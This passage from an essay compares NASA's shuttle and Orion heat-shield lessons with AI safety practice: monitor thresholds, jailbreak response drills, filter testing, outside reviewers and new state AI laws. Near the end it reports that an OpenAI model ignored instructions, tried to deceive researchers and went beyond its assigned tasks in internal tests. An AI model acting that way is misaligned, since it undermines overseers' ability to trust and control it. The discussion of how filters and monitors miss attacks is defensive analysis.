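Only about one flag in 57 would be worth the reviewers' time. With a higher threshold, the monitor might raise only 100 false alarms, but it might also find only ten of the 20 misses. The shuttle's engineers could choose a threshold sensibly because they knew which vibrations were associated with damage. A developer can get similar information by planting known harmful conversations in the records and counting how many the monitor finds, although this tests only the kinds of harmful conversation the developer thought to plant.

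Monitoring in stages is practical on a very large scale. When Anthropic searched for cases of its models breaking into real systems, a simple scan left only about 2 per cent of the transcripts for a model to review. But monitoring can take a long time to find a problem. A classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Monitoring also requires reading or scanning private conversations, which some customers will refuse to allow.

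### A plan for when protection fails

In 1980, before the shuttle's first flight, NASA stopped work on repairing tiles in orbit. It tried again after Columbia and found the problem almost as hard. The astronauts on STS-114 practised repairs on damaged samples, but the Return to Flight Task Group decided, by a slim margin, that nobody had tested the methods enough to trust them in an emergency.

The rescue plan was stronger. If Discovery could not return, its crew would wait on the space station while NASA prepared another shuttle. The panel thought a rescue would work but would certainly end the shuttle programme, and perhaps the station programme too. At the time, NASA planned to have the rescue option for only the first two flights.

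NASA also had the Mission Management Team practise for the next mission in more than ten live simulations, which included a damaged orbiter and the launch of a rescue. During Columbia's flight, the team's meetings had barely touched on the foam. The panel warned that the team would lose the skill again if it stopped practising.

When someone gets past a filter, the developer can block the method, close the account, retrain the filter or take the service offline. It should decide in advance who can order each step, and rehearse the response. A useful drill would be to slip a working jailbreak into the live service and time how long staff take to notice and stop it. Anthropic's 2025 test revealed a software fault that no test of the filter alone would have found, which gives some reason to expect such drills to help. A fast response limits how many people can use a jailbreak, but those who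 have already used it keep the answers they got.

### The Orion heat shield

Heat shield damage surprised NASA again in December 2022, when its Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Orion's shield has 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that carries heat away as it chars and slowly wears off. Inspectors found that pieces of the charred layer had broken off in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were more than an inch deep, according to *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*.

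NASA had run ground tests for this type of re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. But NASA later reported that the tests used much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. Strong heating quickly turns the surface of Avcoat into a porous char, which lets gas escape from below. In the gentler heat between the two dips, the char formed more slowly while the material underneath still gave off gas, so pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked.

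The ground tests missed the failure because they were too harsh. A panel that survives a fast block of foam should survive a slower one, but it would have been wrong to assume that passing a test at high heat meant passing at lower heat. A NASA official quoted by The Space Review described "a lot of little links in the error chain", including a change in the shape of the blocks.

A crew would have survived Artemis I, since the cabin stayed at room temperature. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported that bolts joining the capsule to the module behind it had melted and worn away more than expected, leaving a gap that let in more heat. NASA changed the bolts slightly and added insulation.

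Engineers ran 121 more heating tests and reproduced the cracking in an upgraded test chamber. They also cut about 200 samples from the shield. A few patches of Avcoat had been porous from the start, and none had cracked, which strongly supported the explanation. An independent team led by Paul Hill, who had been the lead flight director for the shuttle's return to flight, agreed with it.

Artemis II already had a shield made of the old material. NASA kept it and changed the capsule's path to avoid the long period of gentle heating. Four astronauts returned safely in April 2026. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reported nine places where char had broken off, against 103 on Artemis I. NASA noted that the first inspections matched the ground tests made after Artemis I, and in October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield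 performed as expected. Later missions are to use a more porous Avcoat.

This safe flight is stronger evidence than a single flight would be by itself, because engineers had already found the cause, reproduced it and predicted an improvement that they could then measure. They still have only one flight on the new path, and NASA will need new tests for the new material.

A filter can have the same weakness as Avcoat. The CNN tests, in which apparent teenagers asked chatbots plainly about attacks, suggest that simple requests are not necessarily easier for complete services to block than elaborate jailbreaks. A developer who tests a filter with elaborate jailbreaks may assume that it will block simpler requests more easily, so tests also need to include polite, ordinary and slightly unusual requests.

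AI developers also face a choice like NASA's between changing the material and changing the path. A developer who finds that a filter fails in one language can retrain it or stop the model from discussing dangerous subjects in that language until a better filter is ready. The second option is quicker and easier to check, but speakers of that language get worse service. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off when Claude Fable 5's safeguards pass a suspicious query to a less capable model, since some of those queries are harmless.

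### Who can stop a launch?

Before the accident, shuttle managers who were responsible for the budget and schedule could also waive technical requirements for parts. NASA then set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, so that waivers also needed the agreement of people who weren't responsible for the budget or schedule. The Return to Flight Task Group approved of this arrangement but noted that some people inside NASA still resisted it.

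The panel had no authority over launches. It reported on 28 June 2005 that the tank might still shed pieces large enough to cripple an orbiter, and NASA launched on 26 July after formally accepting the risk. In a statement published by SpaceRef, some members criticized NASA more harshly than the panel's official findings had. They objected that NASA had committed itself to an early launch date before studying the recommendations in detail, and that the date "drove any number of important implementation decisions". They thought NASA should have worked out the physics of foam loss before deciding how long to ground the shuttle.

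NASA did delay a launch when a test result was clear enough. In April 2005, analysis showed that ice from a pipe on the tank could do unacceptable damage, and managers moved the launch from May to July to fit a heater.

AI developers also have outside reviewers, including METR, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. These reviewers resemble the panel more than the Technical Authority, since they can publish an unfavourable finding but usually can't hold back a model. Their independence also depends on their access to the developer's information. METR's first review of Anthropic's risk report relied on what Anthropic had written, while its second drew on much more private data.

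In September 2026, OpenAI's own staff stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that it would not launch the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

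The failed tests concerned the model's behaviour, so they are not evidence about OpenAI's filters. They show that a developer under commercial pressure will sometimes act on a bad result. It is harder to judge how often this happens, because a company has much more reason to announce that it held back a model for safety than that it overruled a bad result. The company that made the decision was also the one that would have earned money from the launch.

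Holding back a launch can be expensive. After Columbia, NASA grounded the shuttle twice, for about three and a half years in all with one flight in between, which delayed the space station. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, and then the public gains little. This is a serious objection to leaving the decision to each company, and a reason to give all large developers the same duties.

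Three American states have begun to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

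It is too early to know whether these laws will reduce harm. Reporting duties work best on events that everyone recognizes as serious, and California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases where a catastrophic risk has already caused harm or someone has been hurt. A jailbreak that the developer finds and closes before it causes harm would usually not count. NASA's foam losses before 2003 were similar near misses, and they could have prompted a test.

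Audits could fill part of this gap, because an auditor can ask about near misses as well as accidents. They will cost developers money and take up staff time, and a yearly audit may describe a filter that the developer has since retrained several times. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would learn whether it ran the tests it had promised, but not whether those tests included the requests most likely to defeat the filter.
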